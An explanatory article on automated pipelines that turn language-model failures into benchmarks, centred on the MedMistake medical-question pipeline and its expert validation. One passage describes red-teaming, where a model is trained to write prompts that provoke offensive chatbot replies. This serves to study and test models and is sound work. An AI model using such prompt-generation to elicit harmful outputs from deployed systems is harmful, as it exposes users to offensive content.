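# Automated pipelines that build benchmarks from language-model failures, and the human validation they need

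## What a benchmark of failure cases is, and why its construction is being automated

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks that researchers use to compare AI models under one grading rule. For most of the history of language models (programs that learn from large amounts of text to produce more of it, such as those behind ChatGPT), people wrote or collected the questions and supplied the answers. Researchers now give much of that work to language models. In one approach, a chain of model calls searches for errors that a model makes, rewrites each error as a test question and collects the questions into a benchmark.

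*Automatic Replication of LLM Mistakes in Medical Conversations* (Proniakin, Fajardo and colleagues, 2025) includes a simulated consultation in which a patient with anxiety mentions taking ibuprofen and asks about bad interactions. The language model playing the doctor proposes sertraline, an antidepressant in the SSRI class, and replies that there are no major interactions. But taking SSRIs with ibuprofen raises the risk of bleeding in the stomach and gut. This conversation is a *failure case*, an input on which a model gives an output that a judge marks as wrong.

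A *failure mode* is an error that recurs across many failure cases because of a common cause. One consultation is not enough to identify the mode. The model may never have learned about the bleeding, or it may know about it but miss the ibuprofen in a list that also includes an allergy tablet, an EpiPen and a nicotine patch. These explanations predict different further mistakes, so telling them apart requires more failure cases.

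To test other models on the same mistake, someone has to turn the conversation into an *item*, which is one question or task paired with a *reference answer*. The reference answer is the answer or grading criterion that counts as correct. Here the question could be a single message in which the patient describes the anxiety and lists the medicines, and the reference answer could be that any reply proposing an SSRI must warn about bleeding. An item is a *candidate* until somebody accepts it into the benchmark. The *target model* is the model whose mistakes the pipeline searches for or uses to select items. A *held-out model* is any model that played no part in finding or selecting them. Often another language model, the *judge model*, decides whether a reply is right or wrong.

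### Items that stay because a model failed them

An ordinary benchmark samples a subject. One on drug safety would include easy and hard questions in reasonable proportion, so a model's score would estimate how much of the subject it gets right. A *challenge set* is a benchmark deliberately built from inputs that are hard for models. Its builders keep the ibuprofen question because a model got it wrong, and they drop the questions it got right.

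A model can score far lower on a benchmark of failure cases than on an ordinary one. In *Adversarial NLI*, Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019) built a challenge set for natural language inference, the task of deciding whether a statement follows from a passage, contradicts it or does neither. Their first target model, a version of the early language model BERT, scored 91.3% on SNLI, an ordinary benchmark for the task. It scored zero on the first-round test set, which included only items it had already got wrong. In *Dynabench*, Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues (2021) defend such selection, arguing that the worst case matters more than the average one for systems in critical use.

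Selecting for failure raises the share of defective items in a benchmark. A *defective item* is one that is ambiguous, unsolvable, wrongly graded or equipped with a wrong reference answer. It looks just like a model failure because the model's output and the reference answer disagree. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 draft questions have a wrong reference answer, and that a model answers 90% of the sound questions correctly and is marked wrong on all 50 defective ones. A builder who keeps only the failures ends up with 95 sound items and 50 defective ones, so the defect rate rises from 5% among the drafts to about a third in the benchmark. Human checking therefore matters more here than in an ordinary benchmark, and it is not obvious that construction should be automated.

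### Benchmarks wear out

The pressure to automate comes largely from the speed at which benchmarks lose their use. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, examined 60 text benchmarks, drawn mainly from developers' own model reports and from widely cited papers. They call a benchmark saturated when its scores no longer separate the best models reliably, and they measure this with an index:

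S = exp(−R²), where R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE

Here s₁ and s₅ are the scores of the best and fifth-best models, and SE is the standard error of the difference between them. To keep a few very large test sets from dominating, they calculate SE using the square root of the number of items instead of the number itself. They count saturation as high when S is at least 0.7, which means that the two scores differ by less than about 0.6 standard errors. On a test of 10,000 items with scores near 90%, that is a gap of roughly 2.5 percentage points. Saturation was high in 29 of the 60 benchmarks, and even among benchmarks less than two years old the share was 42.9%.

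A benchmark's age and number of items predicted saturation most consistently. Part of the link with size is built into the index, because a larger test has a smaller standard error. Keeping the test questions private made no visible difference, though only four of the benchmarks were private. Akhtar and colleagues recommend larger test sets and regular refreshes, both of which favour automated construction. Hand annotation is slow and expensive, according to *BENCHAGENTS* (Butt, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2024). Until a benchmark exists, developers tend to demonstrate a new capability with anecdotes or small test sets.

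The saturation study also found, however, that expert-curated benchmarks were less saturated than others of comparable age. Fully synthetic benchmarks also showed low saturation, but they are too recent for anyone to say how well they will last.

### From people who fool models to models that test models

Adversarial NLI relied mostly on human labor. A paid writer saw a passage and a label, such as "contradiction", and tried to write a statement that fit the label but that the target model would misclassify. The model answered immediately, and the writer could try again, up to five times in the first round and ten times in later ones. Two other people then checked each apparent error, and a third broke ties. Over three rounds, the model disagreed with the writer on 18.54% of all examples, and the checkers confirmed an error on 9.52% of all examples, about half of the apparent errors. Each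 verified example took nearly five minutes on average.

Dynabench turned this procedure into a public web platform with four tasks. Each new round starts from the strongest models available at the time. As before, people wrote the examples, the model answered them, and other people verified them. Kiela and colleagues noticed that untrained workers were finding it harder to fool the models, and predicted that expert linguists would become essential.

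Generating many test cases from one idea was the first substantial part of the work to be automated. *Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) presents CheckList, a method and tool borrowed from software testing. The user fills in a matrix whose rows are capabilities, such as handling negation, and whose columns are three types of test: simple cases with known answers, changes to the input that should not affect the output (such as swapping one city for another), and changes that should push the output in a known direction. A person still has to think of a capability to test, such as negation, and write a sentence like "I didn't love the food" as a template with slots for the negation, the verb and the noun. A language model suggests words for the slots, and the software produces every combination. One commercial system for detecting sentiment failed 76.4% of the cases in a negation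 test of this kind.

Two papers from 2022 used a language model to write the tests. In AdaTest, described in *Adaptive Testing and Debugging of NLP Models* (Ribeiro and Lundberg, 2022), the model reads a handful of existing tests and writes dozens of new ones. The software runs these on the target model and shows the user the most likely failures. The user accepts the valid ones, which go into the prompt for the next round. Experts found about five times as many failures per minute as they did with CheckList, and people without technical training found about ten times as many as with a tool similar to Dynabench. The user's review was necessary because the model could suggest invalid tests. One required a sentiment classifier not to label "I am tired of being silenced" as negative, even though the sentence is negative.

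Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, used models in place of human testers. One language model wrote half a million questions, a chatbot answered them, and a trained classifier flagged 3.7% of the replies as offensive, giving 18,444 failure cases. When the researchers trained the question-writing model to provoke offensive replies more often, the rate rose above 40%, but the model mostly repeated one successful approach. 78% of its questions contained the word "invisible", as in asking what the chatbot would do if it were invisible. The results also depended on the classifier's accuracy, and Perez and colleagues advise using a classifier with many false positives only to nominate cases for other classifiers or people to confirm.

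The remaining step was to describe what the failure cases had in common, and *Mass-Producing Failures of Multimodal Systems with Language Models* (Tong, Jones and Steinhardt, 2023) automated it with a system called MultiMon. MultiMon looks for failures in CLIP, a model that turns text into lists of numbers on which many image generators depend. If CLIP assigns nearly the same numbers to "a table with a few cups" and "a table with many cups", a generator that relies on it must get at least one of the pictures wrong. MultiMon searches a collection of sentences for such pairs and uses a second text model to confirm that their meanings differ, so the search needs no reference answers. It then prompts GPT-4 with 150 pairs to describe the general types of failure they show, and generates new pairs from those types.

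GPT-4 named 14 failure modes, including negation and quantifiers. It probably drew them from the pairs, since language models that had not seen the pairs named only 2 of the 14. Two of the paper's authors then labelled images without knowing which system had produced the prompts. They found errors in 80% of MultiMon's pairs and in about 20% of those from a baseline that started from random pairs. People no longer produced the failure cases, but the automatic measure of success, a similarity threshold, still depended on human labels.

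### What makes a pipeline agentic

An agentic pipeline makes several model calls with different roles. The models can use tools, such as running code or searching a database, and the result of one step determines what happens in the next. A script that asks a language model once for a hundred questions automates the writing but isn't agentic.

The BenchAgents framework of Butt and colleagues shows the division into roles clearly. It has four, all played by the same model, GPT-4o, under different instructions. One of the two benchmarks they built with it asks for a meeting time that suits everybody:

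- The planning agent reads a description of the task and lists what can vary (two to ten participants, one to seven days) and what can constrain a solution, such as the length of the meeting. It also proposes quality checks and measures of success.
- The generation agent writes code that draws values from those ranges and turns them into a question.
- The verification agent checks each question. Code establishes whether any common time slot exists, and model calls judge whether the wording is clear, complete and consistent with the underlying values.
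- The evaluation agent writes code that tests a model's proposed time against every constraint.

The pipeline produced 2,000 items for calendar scheduling and another 2,000 for writing long texts under constraints. The developers reviewed and edited the plans, and then the code and prompts, before anything ran. One constraint they added by hand, that the meeting must take the first available slot, was among the hardest for every model tested.

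The feasibility check passed 93% of the generated scheduling questions but only 73% of the writing tasks, partly because the generation agent tended to put contradictory demands into one question. The pipeline discarded whatever failed. To test the model-based checks, two people annotated 50 unfiltered items from each benchmark. The checks matched their judgments on 86% to 96% of the scheduling items and 76% to 96% of the writing items, depending on the criterion. The 76% figure is weaker evidence of reliability than it sounds, because a checker that approved everything would do about as well if people approved three-quarters of the items.

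BenchAgents does not search for failures, and its developers did not optimise for difficulty. A pipeline that builds a challenge set also uses the target model's answers to guide construction. *AutoSciBench* (2026) describes a pipeline that revises scientific tasks based on how the model behaves when attempting them, making the tasks harder with each revision.

### The five steps, and the people in them

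Pipelines differ in detail, but the work of getting from a mistake to a benchmark score falls into a common sequence:

1. *Find.* The pipeline puts inputs to a target model, and a judge model or some other test picks out the failure cases.
2. *Rewrite.* A language model turns each case into a candidate. The long consultation about anxiety becomes one message from the patient. A *replication test* then runs the candidate on a model to see whether the original mistake recurs.
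3. *Check by machine.* Code and *model validators*, which are language models that decide whether an item itself is sound, try to remove defective items.
4. *Check by experts.* People qualified in the subject accept, correct or reject what is left. This is *expert validation*, and the share of reviewed items that they accept as sound is the *validity rate*.
5. *Score.* Models answer the accepted items, and code or a judge model marks the answers.

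Recent systems give mixed evidence on how far benchmark construction can run unattended. In *BenchMeUp*, Bouzenia and Pradel (2026) had agents build software-engineering benchmarks from written specifications, at an average of 36 minutes and $0.79 per item. Of the 196 packaged items, 189 (96%) worked end to end with existing techniques. An item can run without a fault and still test the wrong thing, and Bouzenia and Pradel caution that validity beyond execution still needs checking. In *AutoDataBench* (2026), the task is closer to the rewriting step. An agent receives an existing task and a target model's record, and must write a new task of similar structure that "exercises the same modes". No agent scored above 20 out of 100.

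For the ibuprofen item, a program can confirm that the patient's message names the drug, and a second model can confirm that the reference answer matches the judge's notes on the consultation. Neither check establishes that the notes were medically correct, or that a competent doctor would have given the warning in this case. A physician or pharmacist can decide both, but each additional candidate takes more time and money, so the practical question is which of the five steps can run without people.

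## A complete example in medicine, from simulated consultations to 211 validated questions

The ibuprofen consultation comes from MedMistake, a pipeline that Proniakin and colleagues built at Lumos AI. Language models play the patient and the doctor, score the conversation, write up the doctor's mistakes and turn each mistake into a question. Two more models then try to answer each question, and medical experts review some of the questions.

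| Stage | Number | Share of the previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Mistakes extracted from conversations | 7,010 | |
| Replicated by GPT-5 or Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3,390 | 48.4% |
| Reviewed by medical experts | 299 | 8.8% |
| Accepted by the experts | 215 | 71.9% |
| Unique | 211 | 98.1% |

Proniakin and colleagues released all 3,390 replicated items as MedMistake-All and the 211 unique accepted ones as MedMistake-Bench. The experts reviewed 299 items from the larger set and accepted 72% of them. That rate applies to the other 3,091 only if the 299 were a representative sample.

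### The consultation and its score

*MedPI* (Fajardo, Proniakin and colleagues, 2026) describes the simulator that produced the conversations. The simulator has 366 patients, each built from a synthetic health record with diagnoses, medicines, allergies and test results. A language model plays the patient, using memories drawn from the record. After each message from the doctor, another model call rates the patient's state on 27 emotions, and the ratings influence what the patient remembers and says next.

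Every patient has a reason for the visit and a goal. Sixty come because of anxiety, and 12 of those want advice on medication. The model playing the doctor receives only the patient's name and the reason for the visit, so it has to learn about the ibuprofen from the conversation. Nine models played the doctor in a total of 7,097 conversations, with a median length of 13 messages. Two-thirds of the patients are Asian, and only 44 of the 366 are between 35 and 64 years old. This mix does not resemble a real clinic's, and Fajardo and colleagues acknowledge that it is partly unrealistic.

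In the example, the patient has already tried exercise and given up alcohol, and mentions a history of substance dependence. The doctor offers escitalopram, another SSRI, as an alternative to sertraline. Denying the interaction with ibuprofen was a medical error. *Selective serotonin reuptake inhibitors increase risk of upper gastrointestinal bleeding* (Alam, Qasswal and colleagues, 2022) pooled studies of people taking NSAIDs, the class of painkillers that includes ibuprofen, and found a higher risk of bleeding among those who also took an SSRI. A review for prescribers, *Prevention of Gastrointestinal Bleeding in Patients Receiving Direct Oral Anticoagulants*, reports that SSRIs raise the risk by about 55%, and that combining an SSRI with an NSAID may raise it several-fold.

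MedPI scores each conversation on up to 105 dimensions, from empathy to drug interactions. The scale runs from 1 (clearly deficient) to 4 (exemplary), with no neutral midpoint. First, a model writes a short debate about the conversation between imagined experts with opposing views. A separate scorer then reads the conversation and the debate and assigns the scores. GPT-5 averaged between 60% and 70% of the scale in core medical competence and in patient safety. Most models did badly at differential diagnosis, which means listing and ranking the conditions that could explain the symptoms.

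For MedMistake, Proniakin and colleagues describe a committee of two judges, both Gemini 2.5 Flash, one of Google's lighter models. If the two judges correspond to MedPI's two stages, the second starts from the first one's assessment. Even if they work separately, two copies of one model are likely to share many errors. It is also unclear how many dimensions they scored, since the introduction gives 40 and the methods section gives 105.

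The judges caught the ibuprofen mistake, noting under drug interactions that the doctor had denied a well-documented risk of bleeding. How often they are right in general is unknown. The abstract of *MedPI* describes the judges as calibrated, but Fajardo and colleagues say that the judges' agreement with medical experts is still unknown. They also have not measured how much the scores change with a different prompt, random seed or judge model. Other medical benchmarks do compare their judges with experts. In *MedMT-Bench*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) found 91.94% agreement between their model judge and expert annotations.

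### From a low score to a patient's message

Every dimension that scores 3 or below goes on to the next step. Fajardo and colleagues count a 3 as competent, so the threshold includes everything short of exemplary. Another call to Gemini 2.5 Flash then has to pick out the clinically significant errors.

The model turns each error into a structured record with a title, a description, a category, a probable reason for the mistake, tags and a risk level. It is instructed to give concrete details, such as the questions the doctor failed to ask about fever or weight loss, rather than just mention "red flags". Each record should also describe something a judge can recognize in a single reply.

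The ibuprofen record is titled "Misidentified/Downplayed Drug Interaction (SSRI/NSAID)". Its description also lists the doctor's failure to counsel the patient. This record becomes the item's reference answer, rather than an ideal answer written by a physician, so every later judgment compares a reply with the description of the mistake.

Some records don't suit a single-reply format. In one that the experts later accepted, the doctor's mistake was postponing a safety plan "until the end of the consultation" after the patient had mentioned intrusive thoughts. A model that sends only one reply cannot make that mistake. It can leave out the plan, but that is a different mistake, and perhaps a reasonable choice if the model asks about the thoughts first.

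Gemini 2.5 Flash then uses the conversation and the record to write a message in the patient's own words. The message has to include every detail in the record, but only facts that the patient volunteered. These two rules conflict whenever the doctor had to ask for a relevant fact. The message must also sound natural, avoid medical jargon and not request a particular treatment.

The anxious patient's new message describes years of worry about deadlines and surprise changes at work, with constant tightness in the stomach and chest. It mentions loratadine (the allergy tablet), the EpiPen and ibuprofen "for general aches". The rewriting has changed the task, because in the consultation the doctor had already proposed an SSRI when the mistake came. A model that sees only the new message has to propose one itself before there is any interaction to warn about.

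The patient's chest tightness complicates this further, because under several other accepted items it is a mistake to attribute chest tightness to anxiety before ruling out heart trouble. A cautious reply might therefore recommend a heart check and leave medication for later. It would do well on those items but wouldn't include a warning about SSRIs and ibuprofen.

### Trying the question on GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro

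The replication test puts each message to GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Gemini 2.5 Flash then compares each reply with the mistake record and decides whether the model has made the same mistake. In the more detailed of the two judging prompts in the paper's appendix, the judge first notes whether the reply:

- recommends the required action,
- takes the mistaken one,
- defers to a clinician, or
- leaves out something material.

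The mistake counts as replicated if the reply endorses the wrong action or omits the required one. When in doubt, the judge should decide that the mistake was not replicated, unless the plan would predictably lead to it.

A reply clearly repeats the original error if it recommends sertraline to the anxious patient without mentioning bleeding. A reply that recommends therapy and no drug is harder to classify. It makes no false claim about interactions, but a strict judge could still mark the missing warning as an omission.

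A candidate stays in the set if either GPT-5 or Gemini 2.5 Pro fails it, although the abstract's description of the 3,390 items as ones that "GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro" fail suggests that both must. When the researchers later ran the accepted items on 12 models, GPT-5 answered the ibuprofen question correctly and Gemini 2.5 Pro did not, so the item may well have entered the benchmark because only Gemini failed it.

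If both models answer well, the candidate can go through an optional reflection step. A language model receives the message, the correct reply and the target mistake, and writes a harder version, which is tested on the same two models. The reflection prompt does not repeat the earlier rule against inventing facts, and it does not forbid making the question harder by making it vaguer. The reported total of 3,390 does not separate candidates that worked at the first attempt from those that needed a harder version.

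Replication varied widely by category:

| Category | Mistakes | Replicated | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient safety and triage | 1,721 | 1,275 | 74.1% |
| Medication safety | 283 | 206 | 72.8% |
| Contraindications | 791 | 524 | 66.2% |
| Differential diagnosis | 593 | 294 | 49.6% |
| Clinical reasoning and decision making | 800 | 366 | 45.8% |
| Medical knowledge | 707 | 253 | 35.8% |
| First-line treatment | 488 | 96 | 19.7% |
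| Lifestyle and non-drug advice | 523 | 15 | 2.9% |

These rates cover only mistakes that some model had already made in conversation, and the change from a conversation to a single reply probably affects the categories differently. Many safety records concern a question the doctor should have asked or a warning the doctor should have given, and one reply can easily omit either. A model asked about sleep or stress, however, can fit a good deal of lifestyle advice into one message. The rates are therefore weak evidence that models are 25 times worse at safety than at lifestyle advice.

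By this point Gemini 2.5 Flash has scored the conversation, written the record and the patient's message, and judged the replies, so a single medical error in the model could affect all four steps. For example, if it wrongly classified a harmless pair of drugs as dangerous, its record would include a warning as a requirement. GPT-5 would correctly give no warning, and Gemini would count that reply as a replicated mistake.

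The appendix also includes prompts for a model to rate the quality of each mistake and each message from 1 to 10. None of the nine steps in the published method uses these ratings. As described, the pipeline does not separately check whether an item is sound before it reaches the experts.

### What the experts decided

For each item, Proniakin and colleagues asked the experts whether the extracted mistake was valid and whether the generated scenario was valid. The experts looked for clinical accuracy and realism, and had to justify any rejection. They could see an excerpt from the original conversation, the mistake's category and the risk level that the model had assigned. This context helps a reviewer understand the case, but a label such as "critical" may also make the mistake look more convincing.

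They accepted 215 of the 299 items and rejected 84. All 299 had passed the replication test, so more than a quarter of the failures the pipeline had reproduced were judged unsuitable as test items. This is the clearest evidence in the paper that the automated steps were not enough on their own. Because the total combines both questions, readers cannot tell how many items were rejected for bad medicine and how many for an unrealistic patient.

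An item can get a yes on both questions and still lead to unfair grades. The doctor in the original consultation made a mistake about ibuprofen, and the rewritten message sounds like a patient, but this doesn't establish that a good reply to that message must mention bleeding, especially if the reply doesn't propose an SSRI. To find out, an expert would have to answer the message without seeing the record, or check the judge's verdicts on a few real replies.

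The paper omits most of what a reader needs to interpret the 72% acceptance rate: the number of physicians, their specialties, how the researchers chose the 299 items, whether more than one person reviewed each item, and how often reviewers agreed. *Measuring Epistemic Resilience of LLMs Under Misleading Medical Context* (2026), another medical benchmark paper, reports a panel of 14 clinicians from seven countries. If a single physician reviewed all 299 items, the rate might reflect that person's strictness as much as the quality of the items.

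Some signs suggest that the 299 items were not representative. Proniakin and colleagues acknowledge that the study leaves out many specialties other than cardiology and neurology. Differential diagnosis accounts for 294 of the 3,390 replicated items, about 9%, while only 4 of the 215 accepted items fall under diagnostics and workup. The comparison is rough because the researchers categorized the two sets differently. Even so, either few diagnostic items reached the experts or the experts rejected many of them.

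The paper also doesn't give the time the review took, so readers can't calculate the cost per accepted item. Proniakin and colleagues say only that experts can validate finished questions "relatively quickly" compared with inventing scenarios hard enough for leading models. That is plausible, since reading a short case usually takes less time than writing one. But 84 of the reviews produced no usable item, and the argument also depends on validation involving no more than the two questions.

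### Near-duplicates in the final set

Removing four exact repeats reduced the accepted items from 215 to 211, but many near-duplicates remain. The overview of the method mentions semantic clustering to merge duplicate mistakes, but the fuller description mentions only an instruction to group similar issues within one conversation. Under that procedure, the same mistake in two consultations produces two records.

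Proniakin and colleagues count about 11 duplicates on suicide risk assessment alone. They kept these questions because the patients have different backgrounds. That is reasonable for testing how consistently a model handles a problem, but less convincing for an overall score, where suicide risk assessment counts many times and some other clinical skills count once.

The ibuprofen question is also one of six among the 211 that concern bleeding from an SSRI combined with an NSAID. GPT-5 answered four of the six correctly. GPT-5.2 failed the ibuprofen question but answered three of the others correctly, so it probably failed for some reason other than not knowing about the interaction. Mistral Large, the weakest model overall, correctly answered one that GPT-5 got wrong. A builder who had removed five of the six as redundant would have lost this information and might have mistaken a single failure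 for a gap in knowledge.

### How the 12 models scored

The final evaluation covers 12 models that were available at the end of 2025. A judge model marked each reply as correct or incorrect. The percentages use all 215 accepted items as the denominator, including the four repeats. The table shows the totals and the results in three of the 12 categories:

| Model | All items (215) | Heart symptoms (36) | Suicide and self-harm (25) | Drug interactions (24) |
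|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 53% | 83% | 48% | 38% |
| GPT-5 | 44% | 53% | 48% | 58% |
| GPT-5.1 | 39% | 53% | 44% | 29% |
| Grok 4.1 | 32% | 31% | 20% | 8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 32% | 25% | 28% | 21% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 32% | 44% | 16% | 33% |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 29% | 42% | 16% | 21% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 28% | 19% | 16% | 33% |
| Grok 4 | 25% | 22% | 20% | 17% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 20% | 28% | 12% | 8% |
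| GPT-4o | 15% | 11% | 4% | 25% |
| Mistral Large | 13% | 14% | 4% | 8% |

Proniakin and colleagues conclude that the questions are sensitive enough to tell the models apart. The gap between the highest score, 53%, and the lowest, 13%, supports this for the models at the top and bottom of the table. In the middle, the scores of Grok 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro differ by at most one question. Some category results are based on very few questions. Grok 4.1 and GPT-5, for example, share first place in diagnostics and workup with two correct answers out of four. The researchers attribute Gemini 2.5 Pro's low score to its role in selecting the questions, a problem that also applies to GPT-5.

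Some replicated failures did not recur. An item could enter the benchmark only if GPT-5 or Gemini 2.5 Pro failed it, but at least four of the accepted items were later passed by all 12 models, including these two. One of those items was on asking about drug allergies and another was on a plan for urgent asthma attacks. Either the model replied differently the second time or the judge reached a different verdict. Running the replication test several times would show how common this is.

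When every model fails an item, the result is also ambiguous. None of the 12 models passed the item on treating a tight chest as a possible sign of heart trouble. The models may share a serious blind spot, or the record may describe questions a doctor should ask over several turns, and the judge may have marked down every reply that did not ask them all at once.

Most of the accepted records describe something the doctor left out, so the grading may favor long replies. Fajardo and colleagues found that the OpenAI and Grok models scored 20% or less on conciseness and on avoiding repetition, yet OpenAI's GPT-5 family leads on this benchmark. Length cannot fully explain the scores, since Grok 4 reached only 25%. Still, a patient could be worse off with an exhaustive list of warnings than with two good questions, and a benchmark built from single replies would not detect this.

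Proniakin and colleagues acknowledge that a binary verdict hides partly correct answers and that the results depend on the judge model's reliability. They plan to add more judges and measure their agreement. Agreement would show that the verdicts are repeatable, but two models can agree on a false medical claim. Physicians would need to grade a sample of the replies to check for such errors.

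## Finding failures: where to look and how to steer the search

MedMistake took its failure cases from conversations between two language models. A benchmark builder can also start from the questions in an existing benchmark, from an encyclopedia or another knowledge base, or from records of people using a model for their own work. The source limits which mistakes a search can find and largely determines how hard it is to establish the right answer.

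| Raw material | Realism | Coverage | Checking the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated conversations | Simulated users are wordier and more cooperative than people | Any situation the builder can describe | No reference answer exists, so a judge has to say what went wrong |
| Existing benchmark items | Mostly exam-style questions | The benchmark's subjects, and whatever the search reaches from there | The original items have reference answers, but new ones need their own |
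| Knowledge bases | Facts, seldom phrased as users would ask for them | Millions of facts, but little about skill or conduct | A reviewer can compare the answer with the source text |
| Records of real use | Real users with real tasks | Only what these users did and complained about | The log often lacks the files or context that would settle the matter |

### Simulated users and real ones

A simulator can generate a patient with any combination of allergies and medicines, but it is less good at making that patient believable. In *AutoSim* (2026), which compares simulated and real users of a conversational search system, simulated users wrote 37.5 words per message and real users wrote 12.8. A classifier told their messages apart with a score of 0.88, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Better prompts did not solve the problem, and the classifier still easily separated real sessions from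 simulated ones even when the prompt included short messages from real users.

A failure search that uses simulated users can miss failures if those users are easier to deal with than real people. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 451 people with 31 simulators in the role of user, on 165 tasks involving an AI agent. The simulators were too cooperative and showed little realistic frustration or ambiguity, and agents succeeded more often with them than with people.

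The errors run in both directions, however. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) recruited participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria for a set of retail tasks. Simulated users made agents look better than they were on moderately difficult tasks and worse on hard ones. They also triggered different kinds of failure from those that people encountered. A benchmark built from simulated conversations may therefore include mistakes that real users rarely trigger.

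Reading a few transcripts is a poor test of whether simulated users are realistic, because each conversation can seem plausible even when the whole set is too uniform. *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (2026) proposes running simulated users through the same scenarios as real users and comparing the two sets of conversations on eight dimensions.

### Reading failures out of real sessions

Records of real use avoid the problem of the artificial user, but somebody has to find the failures in them. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, collected 20,574 sessions of developers working with coding agents, which edit files and run commands. The sessions came from 1,639 public software repositories and had no reference answers, so the researchers counted an episode as a failure only if the developer visibly objected or corrected the agent.

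In one session, a developer asked why a slide was showing in landscape. The agent treated the question as a complaint and changed the slide format, so the developer had to explain that the whole presentation should be landscape. Few people writing a coding benchmark would think to include this kind of misunderstanding.

GPT-5.4 read the sessions and extracted 29,896 episodes, each with quotations as evidence. The researchers inspected 100 of them and found that the model had often flagged behavior the developer had not minded. It had also marked work as missing when that work could have happened outside the log. They added a second pass, in which GPT-5.4 checked each episode against its evidence, using a prompt that described eight kinds of invalid episode. This pass kept 16,118 episodes, or 53.9%. Two experts then reviewed 200 of these and judged 93% to be genuine.

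In a separate test, Tang and colleagues removed the eight descriptions from the validation prompt and left only the general criterion, which raised the share of episodes that passed from 56.2% to 74.0%. They read 30 of the additional episodes and found that 27 were false positives. At that rate, more than a fifth of the episodes the shorter prompt kept would have been spurious. A builder who looked only at the yield could easily have chosen the shorter prompt, but a person could discover that it was worse by reading about 30 episodes.

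Real logs also have gaps. When a developer fixes the agent's code without mentioning it, the log has no record of the failure, and the sessions came only from people willing to publish them. In 27% of the episodes, the log showed that something had gone wrong but not why. Tang and colleagues recommend saving snapshots of the project along with the conversation. A benchmark builder would need one anyway to give another model the same task.

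### Declaring what a good benchmark looks like

Trying inputs at random wastes most of the budget if the target model usually answers correctly. A search uses earlier results to choose the next input, so it needs some measure of what it is looking for. Li, Kaiyom and colleagues (2025), in *AutoBencher*, wrote that measure down as a formula. Their system looks for a topic *c*, such as the timeline of the Industrial Revolution, that maximizes

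J(c) = Novelty(c) + β₁ × Difficulty(c) + β₂ × Separability(c)

and it considers only topics that count as salient, or important enough to test. The terms have exact definitions:

- Difficulty is the error rate of the best model on questions about the topic.
- Separability is the mean absolute deviation of the models' accuracies from their average, so it rises when the scores are spread out.
- Novelty is 1 minus a rank correlation. A regression predicts each model's accuracy from its scores on older benchmarks, and the correlation compares the predicted ranking with the real one. A normally weak model that does well raises the novelty.
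- Salience is a yes-or-no condition. For most topics the matching Wikipedia article needs at least 500,000 views, while for mathematics the researchers judged salience themselves.

Li and colleagues set β₁ to 1 and β₂ to 10 so that the terms had similar scales.

In each round, GPT-4 proposes five topics and writes 50 questions on each. The target model answers them, and GPT-4 receives the list of topics and accuracies before it proposes five more. After eight rounds, the software calculates J for every topic and picks the best. Only difficulty guides the proposals, because measuring novelty and separability requires running all the models, which would take a lot of compute to do in every round.

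GPT-4 also has what Li and colleagues call privileged information, meaning help that the target model, which has to answer from memory, does not get. For history, GPT-4 reads the relevant Wikipedia articles, and for mathematics it writes Python code to compute the answer. For other languages, it writes the question in English and then uses a translation system. GPT-4 can therefore write questions that it could not have answered unaided, and each factual answer has a source that a reviewer can look up.

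The resulting questions were mostly harder than those in existing benchmarks. The best model's error rate rose from 10% to 44% in history, from 6% to 32% in economics and from 40% to 48% in science. Without feedback on earlier topics, the error rate in history was only 26%, and the science questions were much easier than the human-written ones. On multilingual questions, the best model's error rate was 11% on AutoBencher's set and 61% on the human-written one, although Li and colleagues write that the improvements hold in every domain.

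The search also found surprising weaknesses. For example, Gemini Pro ranked sixth on average on the existing economics tests but sixteenth on questions about Fordism, Henry Ford's system of mass production.

Workers on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, checked the answers and found 5% of them wrong. The rate was 3% in mathematics and economics and about 7% in history and science. Li and colleagues compare this with error rates of 1–5% in human-made datasets. But the 5% covers all the questions, and keeping only the failures would raise the error rate.

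### Following errors through Wikipedia

AutoBencher can test only topics that GPT-4 proposes. In *Discovering Knowledge Deficiencies of Language Models on Massive Knowledge Base*, Song, Ding and colleagues (2025) search the text of Wikipedia directly, using a method they call stochastic error ascent (SEA). Their copy of Wikipedia has 7.1 million articles and 28.8 million paragraphs, too many to test one by one, so SEA relies on the assumption that a model that fails on one paragraph will probably fail on similar ones.

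SEA starts with 40 paragraphs from 13 subject areas. GPT-4o writes multiple-choice questions about each paragraph and rephrases them, so that an odd wording does not decide the result. If the target model gets more than half of a paragraph's questions wrong, the paragraph becomes a starting point for the next round. SEA then finds articles with similar summaries, finds similar paragraphs within those articles, and draws 40 of these paragraphs at random. It also records which paragraphs each starting point led to, and drops the starting point if the model's average error rate on them is below one half.

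Across eight models, the average error rate was 38% on SEA's questions and 30% on an equal number of AutoBencher questions. Part of this difference may be because SEA searched for each model's weaknesses separately, while all the models answered the same AutoBencher questions. Song and colleagues also reported that SEA's cost per error was a ninth of AutoBencher's.

A second comparison is harder to interpret because the researchers counted failed paragraphs for SEA but failed tasks for Automated Capability Discovery, a method in which a model invents tasks from its own knowledge. On those counts, SEA found 40.7 times as many errors.

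Five college-level students compared 1,000 of SEA's answers with their source Wikipedia paragraphs, and every answer passed. This is good evidence that GPT-4o copied the facts correctly, but it doesn't show that the paragraphs were right, that the questions made sense to someone who hadn't read the paragraphs, or that each question had only one correct option.

### Balancing new topics against known weaknesses

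ProbeLLM (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, ICML 2026) divides its search budget between following up past errors and looking elsewhere. A search that only followed past errors could use its whole budget on one weakness, while one that always moved on would never collect enough cases to identify a failure mode.

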